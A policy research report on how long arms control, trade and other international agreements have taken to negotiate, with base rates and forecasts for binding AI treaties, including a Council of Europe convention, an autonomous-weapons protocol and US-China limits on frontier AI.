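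The more serious difference is that duration in this sense can be measured only for signed agreements, so the sample contains no failures and cannot show how often talks fail. Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long* has the same limit. The Doha round of world trade talks, then more than ten years old with no end in sight, prompted the paper, but its average of 28 months comes from 88 concluded trade agreements.

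Leaving out failed talks can also distort the finding about proposers. If difficult security talks tend to collapse when a government starts them but continue slowly to a signature when a UN body does, the surviving government-led talks would be mostly the easy ones and would look quick. Simonelli's result may well be right, but data on finished agreements cannot rule this explanation out.

Failures were common where researchers have tracked them. The failed American and Canadian trade talks that Konken counted add up to at least 161 years of negotiation. Konken and Lee (2021), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations*, found that about a third of the two countries' attempts at bilateral investment treaties failed, as did 50 percent of their attempts at trade agreements. They had expected this difference because trade agreements cover more issues and go deeper. In Konken's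 later paper, the trade figure was 46 percent, so even a careful count of failures depends somewhat on which attempts are included.

Security has at least one dataset of this kind. *Does Issue Linkage Work* (Poast, 2012) combined records of failed alliance negotiations with a database of alliances that states formed between 1860 and 1945. It found that offering trade concessions made an alliance substantially more likely, which could not have been learned from signed alliances alone. A later book by Poast extended the work back to 1815, but as Kim points out in a review symposium (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-7*), it explains what happens after negotiations begin, not why they begin. Cyber norms and frontier AI would be missing even from data like these, because states have never opened treaty negotiations on either.

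Guest looked hard for a dataset on what share of proposed international agreements countries conclude. He was more than 90 percent confident that nobody had published a good one.

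## What sped agreement and what stalled it

The best single predictor of how fast states reached a treaty is how much the leading powers had to give up at the time. Other proposed causes, such as a crisis or a majority vote, mattered in some cases but made no visible difference in others. To test each cause, the table compares two cases that differ mainly in that cause, then gives the case it explains worst.

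| Proposed cause | With it | Without it | Fits worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading powers agree | Outer space: 3.1 years | Cyber norms: none after 28.0 | Landmines: 1.2 years without the United States, Russia or China |
| No demand for inspections | Biological weapons: 2.3 years | Chemical weapons: 23.1 years | Full test ban: no treaty until 1996, though monitoring was good enough by the late 1960s |
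| Narrow subject | Partial test ban: 4.8 years | Full test ban: 37.9 years | Human cloning: a narrow ban was available and failed |
| Little to give up | Blinding lasers: 9 years from the first warning | Autonomous weapons: none after 13.1 | Human cloning: hardly anyone wanted cloned babies |
| A crisis | Partial test ban: nine months after Cuba | Outer space: 3.1 years with no crisis | Atomic energy: no control agreement after Hiroshima |
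| Majority voting | Landmines, outside the CCW: 1.2 years | Landmines, inside the CCW: no ban | Outer space: 3.1 years in a committee that worked by consensus |
| A text already agreed | Outer space: seven months of drafting | Non-Proliferation Treaty: almost three years | Cyber norms: no treaty talks 11 years after the norms |

No pair is a clean experiment. Chemical weapons, for instance, mattered more to armies than biological ones as well as needing more inspection.

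### What the leading powers had to give up

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the Outer Space Treaty together, while the United States and Russia have disagreed for years about whether states need a treaty on cyber operations. But explaining these outcomes by whether the powers agreed is partly circular, because a treaty is itself an agreement between them. American and Russian experts agreed on the eleven cyber norms in 2015 but differed over whether to make such rules binding, and that difference still needs explaining.

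Much of the difference in speed comes from how much a binding rule would make states give up. Neither superpower planned to put nuclear weapons in orbit, but many governments already use the cyber tools that a treaty would restrict. Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons went through the same forum under the same consensus rule, and states banned only blinding lasers, which no major army relied on.

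Once a treaty is signed, it is easy to say that the governments that signed had little to lose. A fairer test of this explanation is whether a leading power had publicly renounced the weapon before negotiators finished the treaty. Both superpowers had said by October 1963 that they would not station nuclear weapons in orbit. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, more than two years before the convention banning them opened for signature. The American secretary of defence renounced blinding lasers a month before the protocol banning them. In 1990 the superpowers agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. No leading power has renounced cyber operations or autonomous weapons in the same way.

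A ban on cloning babies would have burdened governments very little, but many of them would accept it only together with a ban on cloning research, which Britain and others wanted to continue. A treaty's burden on states can therefore come from the provisions attached to it as well as from its main rule.

### Verification as an obstacle and as an excuse

A government that dislikes a treaty can always say that nobody could verify it, so the objection is hard to take at face value. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) separates two problems that states face in turn. They must first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, and then enforce the one they choose. Verification is part of enforcement, but talks often fail earlier, during bargaining.

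Inspection was a real difficulty for both the American and Soviet governments in disarmament talks in the 1950s. American officials argued that disarmament was unenforceable without inspectors on Soviet territory, and the Soviet government expected those inspectors to spy. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that they would, Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese."

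However, Fearon also cites a June 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state. Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He supported Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial inspection largely because it would deflect public pressure for arms control. Fearon concludes that poor verification did prevent some serious bargaining, but that the wish to hold out for better terms was the larger obstacle.

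After reconnaissance satellites arrived in the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles from above. This made possible the first strategic arms agreements, signed in 1972. The two governments still had to argue about which missiles to count, what levels to allow and where each side could place its missile defences.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided the verification problem because each country could detect a violation and respond with its own tests. Verification alone does not explain why the full ban was delayed after the late 1960s.

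Biological weapons are harder to inspect than chemical weapons, yet the treaty banning them came first. How hard a ban is to verify doesn't predict delay well unless the weapon is also militarily important.

### Narrower treaties

Leaving out underground tests allowed three governments to finish a nuclear test ban treaty in ten days. But the Soviet Union had rejected nearly the same text in August 1962, so narrowing the subject worked only once Soviet leaders also wanted a deal. Cybercrime is a weaker example of narrowing, because it is a separate subject from state conduct rather than a part of it.

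Studies of trade negotiations also link scope to speed. In *Seal the Deal?*, Lechner and Wüthrich (2016) studied 198 negotiations since 1990. They measured how much of each agreement was new by comparing it with its members' earlier agreements on 152 points, such as investment and product standards. Democracies generally finished faster than autocracies, which the researchers attribute to elected leaders' wish to show voters results. This advantage disappeared once an agreement required new commitments on about 19 percent of the points. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* also found that deeper trade agreements took longer to negotiate and ratify.

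Narrowing a treaty's scope fails when one side thinks that leaving a subject out permits something it opposes, as supporters of a total ban did in the cloning talks. The Soviet Union and the United States both wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons underground, so leaving underground tests out of the test ban made it more attractive to them.

### Crises and texts that were ready

The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty opened for signature the following August. Hiroshima was a far greater shock, but the talks that followed it had failed within 14 months. Neither the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid nor the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018 led to treaty talks. Other crises set agreement back, as when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960.

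International crises are so common that almost every treaty follows a recent one. They may speed agreement mainly when a usable text already exists. The Western draft of the partial test ban was two months old when the Cuban missile crisis began, and diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating a chemical weapons ban for years when Iraq gassed Halabja in 1988. After Hiroshima, diplomats had to start from nothing. This explanation is a guess based on a few cases, and even after Halabja the chemical weapons treaty took almost five more years.

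An agreed declaration saves time in drafting a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union worked from the 1963 principles and needed about seven months to negotiate the Outer Space Treaty. They took almost three years to conclude the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the first American draft of August 1965, although that subject was also harder. But an agreed declaration does not ensure that states start negotiating. More than two years passed before states began turning the space principles into a treaty, and after 11 years they have not begun to do the same for the cyber norms.

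### Why unanimity causes delay

Of the cases on record, the landmine talks come closest to a test of voting rules, because the weapon was the same and the separate treaty banning it was signed only 19 months after the CCW failed to do so. But the organisers of that treaty had also left out states that opposed a ban, so the voting rule was not the only change.

*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain why a unanimity rule can delay agreement even when everyone would gain from agreeing at once. In the model, a group must divide a fixed sum. Before each round, every member may announce the smallest share it will accept, as a government might do in a speech to its own voters. Each announcement holds with probability ρ. Otherwise, the member finds an excuse to back down for that round. A randomly chosen member then proposes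 a division, and if too few accept it, the group tries again later, when the sum is worth less.

Under unanimity, everyone has to accept, so the proposer must satisfy each demand that has held. Each member is tempted to ask for nearly all the gains and hope that the others back down. There is always an equilibrium, a situation in which no member gains by changing its own behaviour, where everyone does this. The group can then agree only in a round where at most one demand holds. With n members, the chance of that is

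nρ(1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − ρ)ⁿ

Members reach agreement in a round when at most one member's demand holds. If each demand has an even chance of holding, three members agree in half of all rounds and need two rounds on average. Ten members agree in about 1 percent of rounds and need 93 on average.

More cooperative equilibria may also exist, but only if demands usually hold. When members often back down, each has a reason to overreach and collect what the others give up. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that some delay is unavoidable if ρ is below

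((n − 1) / (2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1))

This is 63 percent for three members and 92 percent for ten, so a larger group needs much firmer commitments before immediate agreement is possible.

The delay disappears if the rule requires the consent of all members but one. A proposer can leave out whoever demands the most, so each member tries to ask for less than the others. In the model, this small change works as well as simple majority voting.

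*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports an experiment that gives weaker support. In it, 101 Oxford students divided £20 in groups of three or £50 in groups of seven, and the money halved after each failed round.

| Share of first-round proposals that passed | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

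Requiring unanimity and enlarging the group both made proposals fail more often, but the effect of unanimity was no larger in groups of seven than in groups of three. Even when all seven students had to agree, two thirds of proposals passed. Each failure cost the students half the money, which gave them a stronger reason to settle than most diplomats have.

The model's main limit when applied to treaties is that an outvoted member cannot leave, and the group divides the full sum whether or not that member agrees. A state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to join, and the treaty may then be worth much less to the others. The General Assembly outvoted India on the comprehensive test ban in 1996 but could not stop it from testing. Conversely, the Outer Space Treaty shows that a consensus rule does little harm when the states that matter most have already settled the text between them.

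### More parties, longer talks

Trade researchers have measured how the number of negotiators affects the length of talks. Moser and Rose took 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and searched news reports for the dates on which the start of talks and the eventual deal were announced. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much each characteristic of the talks raises or lowers the chance that ongoing talks conclude at any given moment. The previous section used a constant yearly rate, but a Cox model lets this chance rise or fall as the talks go on.

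| Characteristic | Coefficient | Effect on the chance of concluding at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many parties | −0.642 | 36% lower |
| Parties from more than one region | −0.687 | 50% lower |
| Trade twice as large relative to the economy | 0.585 | 50% higher |
| Twice the average income | 0.245 | 19% higher |

The coefficient for regions converts directly to exp(−0.687), or 0.50. The other three apply to logarithms, so the effect of doubling the number of parties is 2 to the power of −0.642, or 0.64. Countries that already traded heavily with each other were no quicker, which surprised the two researchers. The results for parties and regions held up when they added other characteristics, such as population size. Lechner and Wüthrich also found that each extra member lengthened talks by about 2 percent.

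Moser and Rose also see a pattern of longer talks with more participants in the worldwide trade rounds. The first, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. The early rounds fit this pattern less well. The 1950–51 round had 38 participants and took seven months, while the round five years later had 26 and took 16 months. Later rounds also covered more subjects, so the number of countries cannot fully explain why they took longer.

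### Agreements that expire

Governments may also bargain harder when they expect an agreement to last. Fearon points out that states are more likely to keep an agreement if they expect to deal with each other for decades, because they would lose future cooperation by cheating. But good terms also become more valuable, since a government will have to live with them for longer. Each side then has more reason to wait for the other to give way, even though both lose from the delay.

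*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (*International Organization*, 2014) tested Fearon's idea on a random sample of agreements on several subjects. Agreements with no fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with a fixed term or a short expected life. Negotiators in a hurry could therefore add an expiry date, at the risk of a less durable agreement.

The comparison does not prove that expiry dates save time, because governments may put them on simpler agreements that would have been quick anyway. The arms treaties also fit the finding poorly. The partial test ban, the Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention have no expiry date and were among the fastest, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had a fixed first term, took longer than any of them.

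Lechner and Wüthrich studied another kind of flexibility, clauses that let a government temporarily suspend its trade commitments. Agreements with more of these clauses took less time to negotiate, and those with strict conditions on using them took longer. All the treaties in question let members leave after giving notice, which may also have shortened talks, but nobody has tested this for arms control.

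### How far trade findings carry over to security

Fearon argues that states negotiating over tariffs or missiles face much the same bargaining problem, because they almost always have to choose among several possible agreements before they can enforce one. The finding on expiry dates also draws on agreements in several subjects, so it should apply more widely than findings from trade alone.

The effect of the number of negotiating states on trade deals probably applies only in part to security treaties. Two or three governments spent almost five years on the partial test ban, while a much larger group finished the landmine treaty in 14 months. The number of states that can block a security treaty, or make it pointless by staying out, seems to matter more than the number negotiating it. A regional trade deal can usually work without any particular outsider, but a nuclear test ban is worth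 little to a country whose main rival has not joined.

Trade agreements are also easier to verify than arms agreements. Trading partners can see most tariffs, and an exporter charged an illegal one will complain. There may be nobody to report a hidden weapons programme, and misjudging it could be fatal. Trade negotiators can offer a reluctant country market access as compensation, but a government that thinks a weapon protects its survival is harder to compensate.

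Simonelli found that the identity of the first proposer had opposite effects in security talks and in talks on other subjects. This is direct evidence that a result from one field may not hold in the other. The trade samples also leave out failed talks, though failure is the more common worry in security.

### Do declarations prepare treaties or replace them?

One view is that declarations make treaties easier to negotiate, because states settle the wording while little is at stake and later drafters reuse it. The opposing view is that declarations reduce the pressure for a treaty, because governments can show the public that they have acted and then stop.

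The 1963 space declaration is the best evidence that declarations help prepare treaties, since all nine of its principles reappeared in the Outer Space Treaty. Similarly, the Council of Europe's AI convention took its definition of an AI system almost word for word from the OECD. The declarations on landmines and cluster munitions supplied wording too, but in them states also promised a ban by a stated year, and the treaties followed within two years.

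Deadlines that negotiators set themselves do not always work. In worldwide trade talks, according to Fearon, they have been largely useless. The decisive concessions in the 1960s came only when the American government's negotiating authority from Congress was about to expire. The organisers of the landmine treaty could keep to their date because they were willing to finish without governments that were not ready.

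A declaration may also replace a treaty instead of leading to one. The strongest examples are the three sets of space principles that the UN adopted between 1982 and 1992 and the cloning declaration of 2005, none of which led to a treaty. Opponents of new law can also present a non-binding text as the better choice, as the United States did for autonomous weapons in November 2026. The partial test ban was a treaty, but it may have similarly reduced the pressure for a full ban.

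Neither list settles the question, because governments that do not want a treaty are more likely to choose a declaration. Delegates working on cloning turned to a declaration after they had already given up on a convention, so the declaration cannot have caused the convention to fail. Showing that a declaration replaced a treaty would require a case in which treaty talks were going well until states adopted the declaration, and none of the eight cases fits that description.

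There is better evidence that declarations help prepare treaties, but it covers only the drafting, and even there the help may be limited. Fearon argues that governments bargain hardest over terms they expect to bind them. If he is right, easy agreement on a declaration may mean only that nobody has yet pressed their objections. American senators, for example, questioned the wording on sharing the benefits of space only once it was in a treaty.

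### What the fast treaties lacked

| Treaty | Years to signature | Main means of verification | Leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 1.2 | Members' own reports | United States, Russia and China outside |
| Cluster munitions | 1.8 | Members' own reports | United States, Russia and China outside |
| Biological weapons | 2.3 | None | United States and Soviet Union joined |
| Outer space | 3.1 | Visits on the Moon, none in orbit | United States and Soviet Union joined |
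| Partial test ban | 4.8 | Each state's own instruments | China and France outside |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.6 | IAEA inspectors | China and France outside until 1992 |
| Chemical weapons | 23.1 | International inspectors | United States and Russia joined |
| Full test ban | 37.9 | Monitoring network, with inspections once in force | United States and China have not ratified |

None of the five treaties that opened for signature within five years has international inspectors checking its main ban. Two of them also lack the United States, Russia and China. The chemical weapons treaty is the only one in the table under which inspectors check all the leading powers' own weapons, and it took 23 years.

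The partial test ban came closest to avoiding this trade-off, because both superpowers joined and could check compliance from a distance. The IAEA's 1956 Statute was another partial exception. It was ready less than three years after Eisenhower's speech, provided for inspectors and included both superpowers, but it did not require any country to give up a weapon.

Taking longer did not guarantee a stronger treaty either, as the full test ban shows. Negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty saved time by leaving most inspection details until after signature, but the treaty required inspections only in countries that had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

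## What the record forecasts for binding AI agreements

In 2023 Oliver Guest, of the research group Rethink Priorities, forecast how long the United States and China would take to agree to ban large AI training runs likely to produce powerful systems that act against their makers' intentions. The agreement would also let inspectors check data centres. He counted from what he called a risk awareness moment, when people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible. If both officials and the public reached that point, he expected a signed agreement about four years later, with a 90 percent range of two to eight years. But he gave only a 40 percent chance that the two governments would start serious talks.

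### How Guest arrived at four years

Guest averaged the time that five groups of past agreements took, and gave more weight to the groups he considered most relevant.

| Group of past agreements | Weight | Mean years | Weight × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on the main categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
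| Safeguards agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Those on security that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Total | 100% | | 4.54 |

The safeguards agreements do not belong with the rest. Guest timed them from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the day its inspection agreement entered into force. The other four groups run from the start of negotiations, or the first written proposal, to signature. Without the safeguards agreements, the weighted average falls by more than a year:

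(4.54 − 1.88) / 0.80 = 3.3 years

The last two groups together account for half the weight in the average, and one is a subset of the other. All five groups include only agreements that states completed, so the average leaves out every attempt that failed.

Guest lowered his figure from 4.5 years to four mainly because he expected frightened governments to hurry. The reduction is effectively more than half a year, because his four years also include the time between the alarm and the start of talks, which most of the historical averages omit.

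He treated the risk of failure separately. He gave a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would agree among themselves on what to propose, and then a 70 percent chance that serious talks with China would follow:

0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, or about 40 percent

Both figures are judgements that assume advocates push hard for an agreement. Together with his range for the timing, they imply a 20 percent chance of a signed agreement within four years of the alarm and 38 percent within eight. Quoting only the four years makes his forecast sound much more hopeful than it was.

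One respondent to Guest argued that governments might need only one to two years, especially if they agreed in principle first and settled the details later, but still used Guest's figure of four years because Guest had researched the question more thoroughly. The last stage of negotiation can be very short. The final talks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty took ten days, though the three governments had by then been negotiating on and off for almost five years.

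Guest was also optimistic about what happens after signature. He gave a 70 percent chance that within six months of signing, the agreement would be in force or states would mostly be following it informally. Of the five finished treaties in the base-rate table, only the partial test ban entered into force that fast, and the median was 1.7 years.

### Figures from prediction platforms

Metaculus, an online platform that combines many people's forecasts, has several questions about agreements between the United States and China. The oldest figures below come from its *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), and the October 2025 figures come from its question collection *Forecasting AI Futures*.

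| Question | Date of forecast | Before 2029 | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Mid-2025 | – | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| The same | October 2025 | – | 16% | 25% | – |
| Both have signed such a treaty | October 2025 | – | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| They agree to limit frontier AI development | June 2026 | 9% | – | – | – |

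Only 22 people had answered the second question and 26 the third, so a few new respondents could move either figure. Some of the gap between the two figures may come from the wording, because a state can sign a treaty and never become a party to it. A treaty that only monitored AI would also count for both questions.

The June 2026 figure is the most relevant because it concerns actual limits. A 9 percent chance over two and a half years is about 3.7 percent a year. If that rate continued, the chance would be about 16 percent by the end of 2030 and 30 percent by the end of 2035.

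Forecasters give higher odds to new AI institutions than to limits on AI. In July 2026, Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* stood at 35 percent for an organisation with at least three G7 members. In March 2026, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, stood at 23 percent for an enforced halt by the end of 2033. That market had very little trading, and its figure looks high compared with the Metaculus figures for weaker measures.

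### Four agreements, forecast separately

The ranges in the last two columns are this report's own estimates. They are the base rate adjusted by judgement, so they are not statistical confidence intervals.

| Agreement | Clock starts | Base rate | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention enters into force | 5 September 2024 | Median of 3.1 years for five similar treaties | 75–90% | 92–97% |
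| CCW parties adopt a binding protocol on autonomous weapons | 15 November 2019 | 9% by 2030, 19% by 2035 | 3–8% | 10–20% |
| UN framework convention on AI opens for signature | September 2026 | 22–38% by 2030, 48–65% by 2035 | 4–10% | 20–35% |
| United States and China sign binding limits on frontier AI | 1 November 2023 | 33% by either date | 5–10% | 15–25% |

The Council of Europe convention is the only one of the four with a finished text, but it still needs four ratifications. The Budapest Convention took 2.6 years from opening to entry into force, and the cloning protocol took 3.1. According to dates published by the Council of Europe, a protocol on preventing terrorism took 1.7 years, one to its human rights convention took 4.8, and one on landscapes took 4.9. At the end of 2030, the AI convention will have been open for more than six years, longer than any of these took. However,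 all of them did enter into force, so the comparison somewhat overstates how certain the AI convention is to do the same.

Seven of the 15 member states that have signed are candidates to join the EU. They will have to align their laws with its AI Act anyway, which should make ratification easier. But none of the 15 has ratified yet. In June 2026, nearly two years after Britain signed, Lord Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords when it planned to ratify, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The fifth ratification must arrive by the end of August 2030 for the convention to be in force that year.

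A protocol on autonomous weapons is much less likely. After their seventh year, the nine cases produced treaties at a rate of only 2.4 percent a year, and talks on autonomous weapons have just passed that point. The new expert group's report, due in 2028, gives governments an occasion to decide, but the United States and Russia can each block the result, so a change in US policy would not be enough by itself. The 2035 range is higher mainly because both countries would have time to change governments or lose their lead in such weapons.

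A treaty outside the CCW is more likely, at perhaps 10 to 20 percent by 2030 and 35 to 50 percent by 2035. States finished the landmine and cluster munitions treaties within two years of declaring that they wanted them. They might make a similar declaration if the expert group fails in 2028, and some are already organising. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026) describes a September forum in New York that six governments sponsored with the ICRC, the UN human rights office and others. But many governments may still prefer to wait for the United States.

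The time to a UN framework convention is counted from the September 2026 declaration that called for binding oversight of frontier AI. The lower base rates in the table come from the nine cases. The higher rates also include the four treaties that some or all leading powers stayed out of. Including them is reasonable here because the General Assembly can adopt a convention by majority vote.

The estimates are much lower than either set because nobody has a mandate to negotiate. The Assembly ordered talks on the climate convention in December 1990, and the convention opened for signature in June 1992. The UN cybercrime convention took 5.8 years from mandate to signing. If the Assembly ordered AI talks at the end of 2027, a treaty would be signed in mid-2029 on the climate timetable and in late 2033 on the cybercrime timetable. Signing before 2031 therefore requires both an early mandate and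 quick talks. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed leaders' calls for coordination at the UN but said the urgency required practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

### Washington and Beijing

Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, so their wait has lasted 3.1 years. The Kaplan–Meier figures from the nine cases can be restricted to subjects that were still waiting at that point. At the end of 2030 the wait will be just over seven years, which gives

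1 − 0.519 / 0.778 = 0.33

The figure for 2035 is the same, because no treaty in the table came between seven and 23 years after its declaration. One in three is too high for an AI treaty, because all the finished treaties grew out of declarations made before 1970, and the upper limit for the four newer cases is only 26 percent by 2030. Superpowers also usually gave up a weapon publicly before they signed a treaty against it, and neither government has offered to stop training more capable models.

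China and the United States have at least begun to talk more often. In May 2026, their leaders agreed in Beijing to open an official dialogue on AI (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). Before their next meeting, *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reported that worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. At that summit in Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, but made no major breakthroughs (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

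In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

None of these steps limits AI models, and the dialogue may not be meant to. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two sides use the dialogue to exchange assessments of specific risks and ways to reduce them, rather than to negotiate. That could build trust and a shared view of the danger, but it would postpone bargaining over limits.

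September 2026 probably wasn't Guest's risk awareness moment. He required alarm among both officials and the public, strong enough to make extreme measures possible, and the Trump administration was still rejecting global governance of AI in February. The estimate of 5 to 10 percent is therefore a quarter to a half of the roughly 20 percent his figures would otherwise give by September 2030. It is also below the Metaculus figures, partly because those would count non-binding agreements and ones that only monitor AI.

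### Reasons to distrust the record

AI may be worth far more to governments than anything they have agreed to limit before. The superpowers gave up little when they banned weapons in orbit, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments negotiating over AI to believe that unrestricted development would bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth. This objection has no complete answer, and it is the main reason the estimate for the United States and China is so far below the base rate. Negotiators could ask governments to give up less by restricting only the largest training runs and leaving ordinary uses alone, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention left the chemical industry in business, but those runs may be what each government most wants to keep.

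Private companies build AI, which was not true of hydrogen bombs, but a treaty could still cover them because states have often promised to control their own companies. The Outer Space Treaty makes states answerable for private launches, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial plants. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, published by China Focus at the University of California, San Diego, treats the AI industry's structure as an advantage. Tariffs and export controls came after companies had built trade links that were hard to undo, whereas a handful of laboratories still carry out most American frontier training. A rule made now could therefore hold, though the article warns that this will not last. A few large companies can also lobby more effectively than many small ones, so having few companies helps more with inspection than with negotiating the treaty.

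A disaster might change the outlook within months. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. The historical cases give this only partial support, because a treaty soon followed the Cuban missile crisis but none followed Hiroshima. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 78 percent chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. The possibility of a crisis is a reason to keep the ranges wide, especially for 2035, more than to raise the central estimate.

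AI might also speed up diplomacy by comparing drafts and suggesting wording, which would help small delegations such as Kiribati's. But drafting seldom took the most time. Better tools might have shortened the seven months of work on the Outer Space Treaty, but not the two years before that, when little happened.

Help with verification could matter more. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. AI systems could search the resulting records for signs of cheating. But each government would first have to trust the system doing the checking, and Washington is unlikely to accept a Chinese model as an inspector, or Beijing an American one. Even with perfect monitoring, the two sides would still have to negotiate what to limit.

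### Four years compared with the pace of AI

American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an estimate that Finke cites. Four years of talks would last almost seven times as long as that gap. Finke also notes that a developer has built a frontier data centre in around four months. Negotiations could begin with one country clearly ahead and end with several countries able to train the models the treaty is meant to cover.

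The comparison is worse if AI starts to improve much faster. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected about 32 months between a weak form of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across many tasks, and the first superintelligence, which would far exceed them. If the weaker system caused Guest's moment of alarm, his typical agreement would arrive 16 months after superintelligence. He imagined a roughly lognormal distribution of durations, with a long tail of slow negotiations, so only about 17 percent of successful negotiations would finish within 32 months. He also gave a 60 percent chance that serious talks never start, which lowers the chance of an agreement in time to about 7 percent.

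A treaty limit that is strict when diplomats agree on it might also be loose by the time it takes effect. Finke points out that a fixed cap on computing power would not stop AI progress, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms.

States have dealt with similar problems by describing in general terms what they wanted to prevent. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so it covers substances that nobody had invented in 1993. An AI treaty could likewise contain a general duty and leave technical thresholds to a body that can revise them quickly. Governments would then have to accept limits set after they signed.

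### Designs for a quicker agreement

Postponing a treaty's restrictions is one way to make it easier to sign. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes that Trump and Xi sign a conditional treaty, which would restrict development only if models came too close to being able to cause global threats. A network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, would decide whether a model was safe. A government that doubts the danger could sign and expect to lose nothing. The dispute might return when the institutes had to declare a particular company's model unsafe. Both governments would have to give the institutes that power before either knew whose model would be declared unsafe first.

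Another approach is to draft a treaty before governments want one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and include verification. It aims to stop superintelligence development until developers can build it safely. Few governments would sign it today, but a ready draft helped the 1963 test ban talks, and preparing one takes very few resources.

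States could rely on informal agreements until a treaty is in place, but a government could abandon one without breaking any law. Guest thought the most practical route was for the United States and its allies to agree informally among themselves before negotiating a treaty with China. He also expected governments to adopt some restrictions during the talks to show good faith. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 was a step of this kind, but it lasted just under three years, and Guest expected an AI agreement to take four.

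Exit clauses might make governments less afraid of being trapped. Finke surveyed nine arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover how one member can leave. For AI, Finke recommends that the limits last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when to relax them. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest data centre took to build. The notice would give the others some time to respond if an outsider was catching up. Four months is fairly short, since 72 percent of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites had longer notice periods.

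The finding that fixed-term agreements took half as long to negotiate gives this design some support. But companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the treaty's final year buying chips and preparing larger training runs, then start those runs as soon as it expired. Giving an organisation the power to extend the limits would reduce that incentive, but governments would give up some control over when the limits ended.

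The most speculative proposal is to build AI agents that follow treaties. An agent working for a ministry or an army would check each task against its country's treaty obligations and refuse any that broke them. If other governments could confirm that a rival used only such agents, they would need fewer inspectors and might be willing to sign sooner. To confirm it, they would have to know that the agents they had tested were the ones in use and that nobody had changed them since. Checking whether a drone still needs a human's permission to fire poses the same difficulty. Someone would also have to decide how an agent should interpret clauses that diplomats left vague on purpose.
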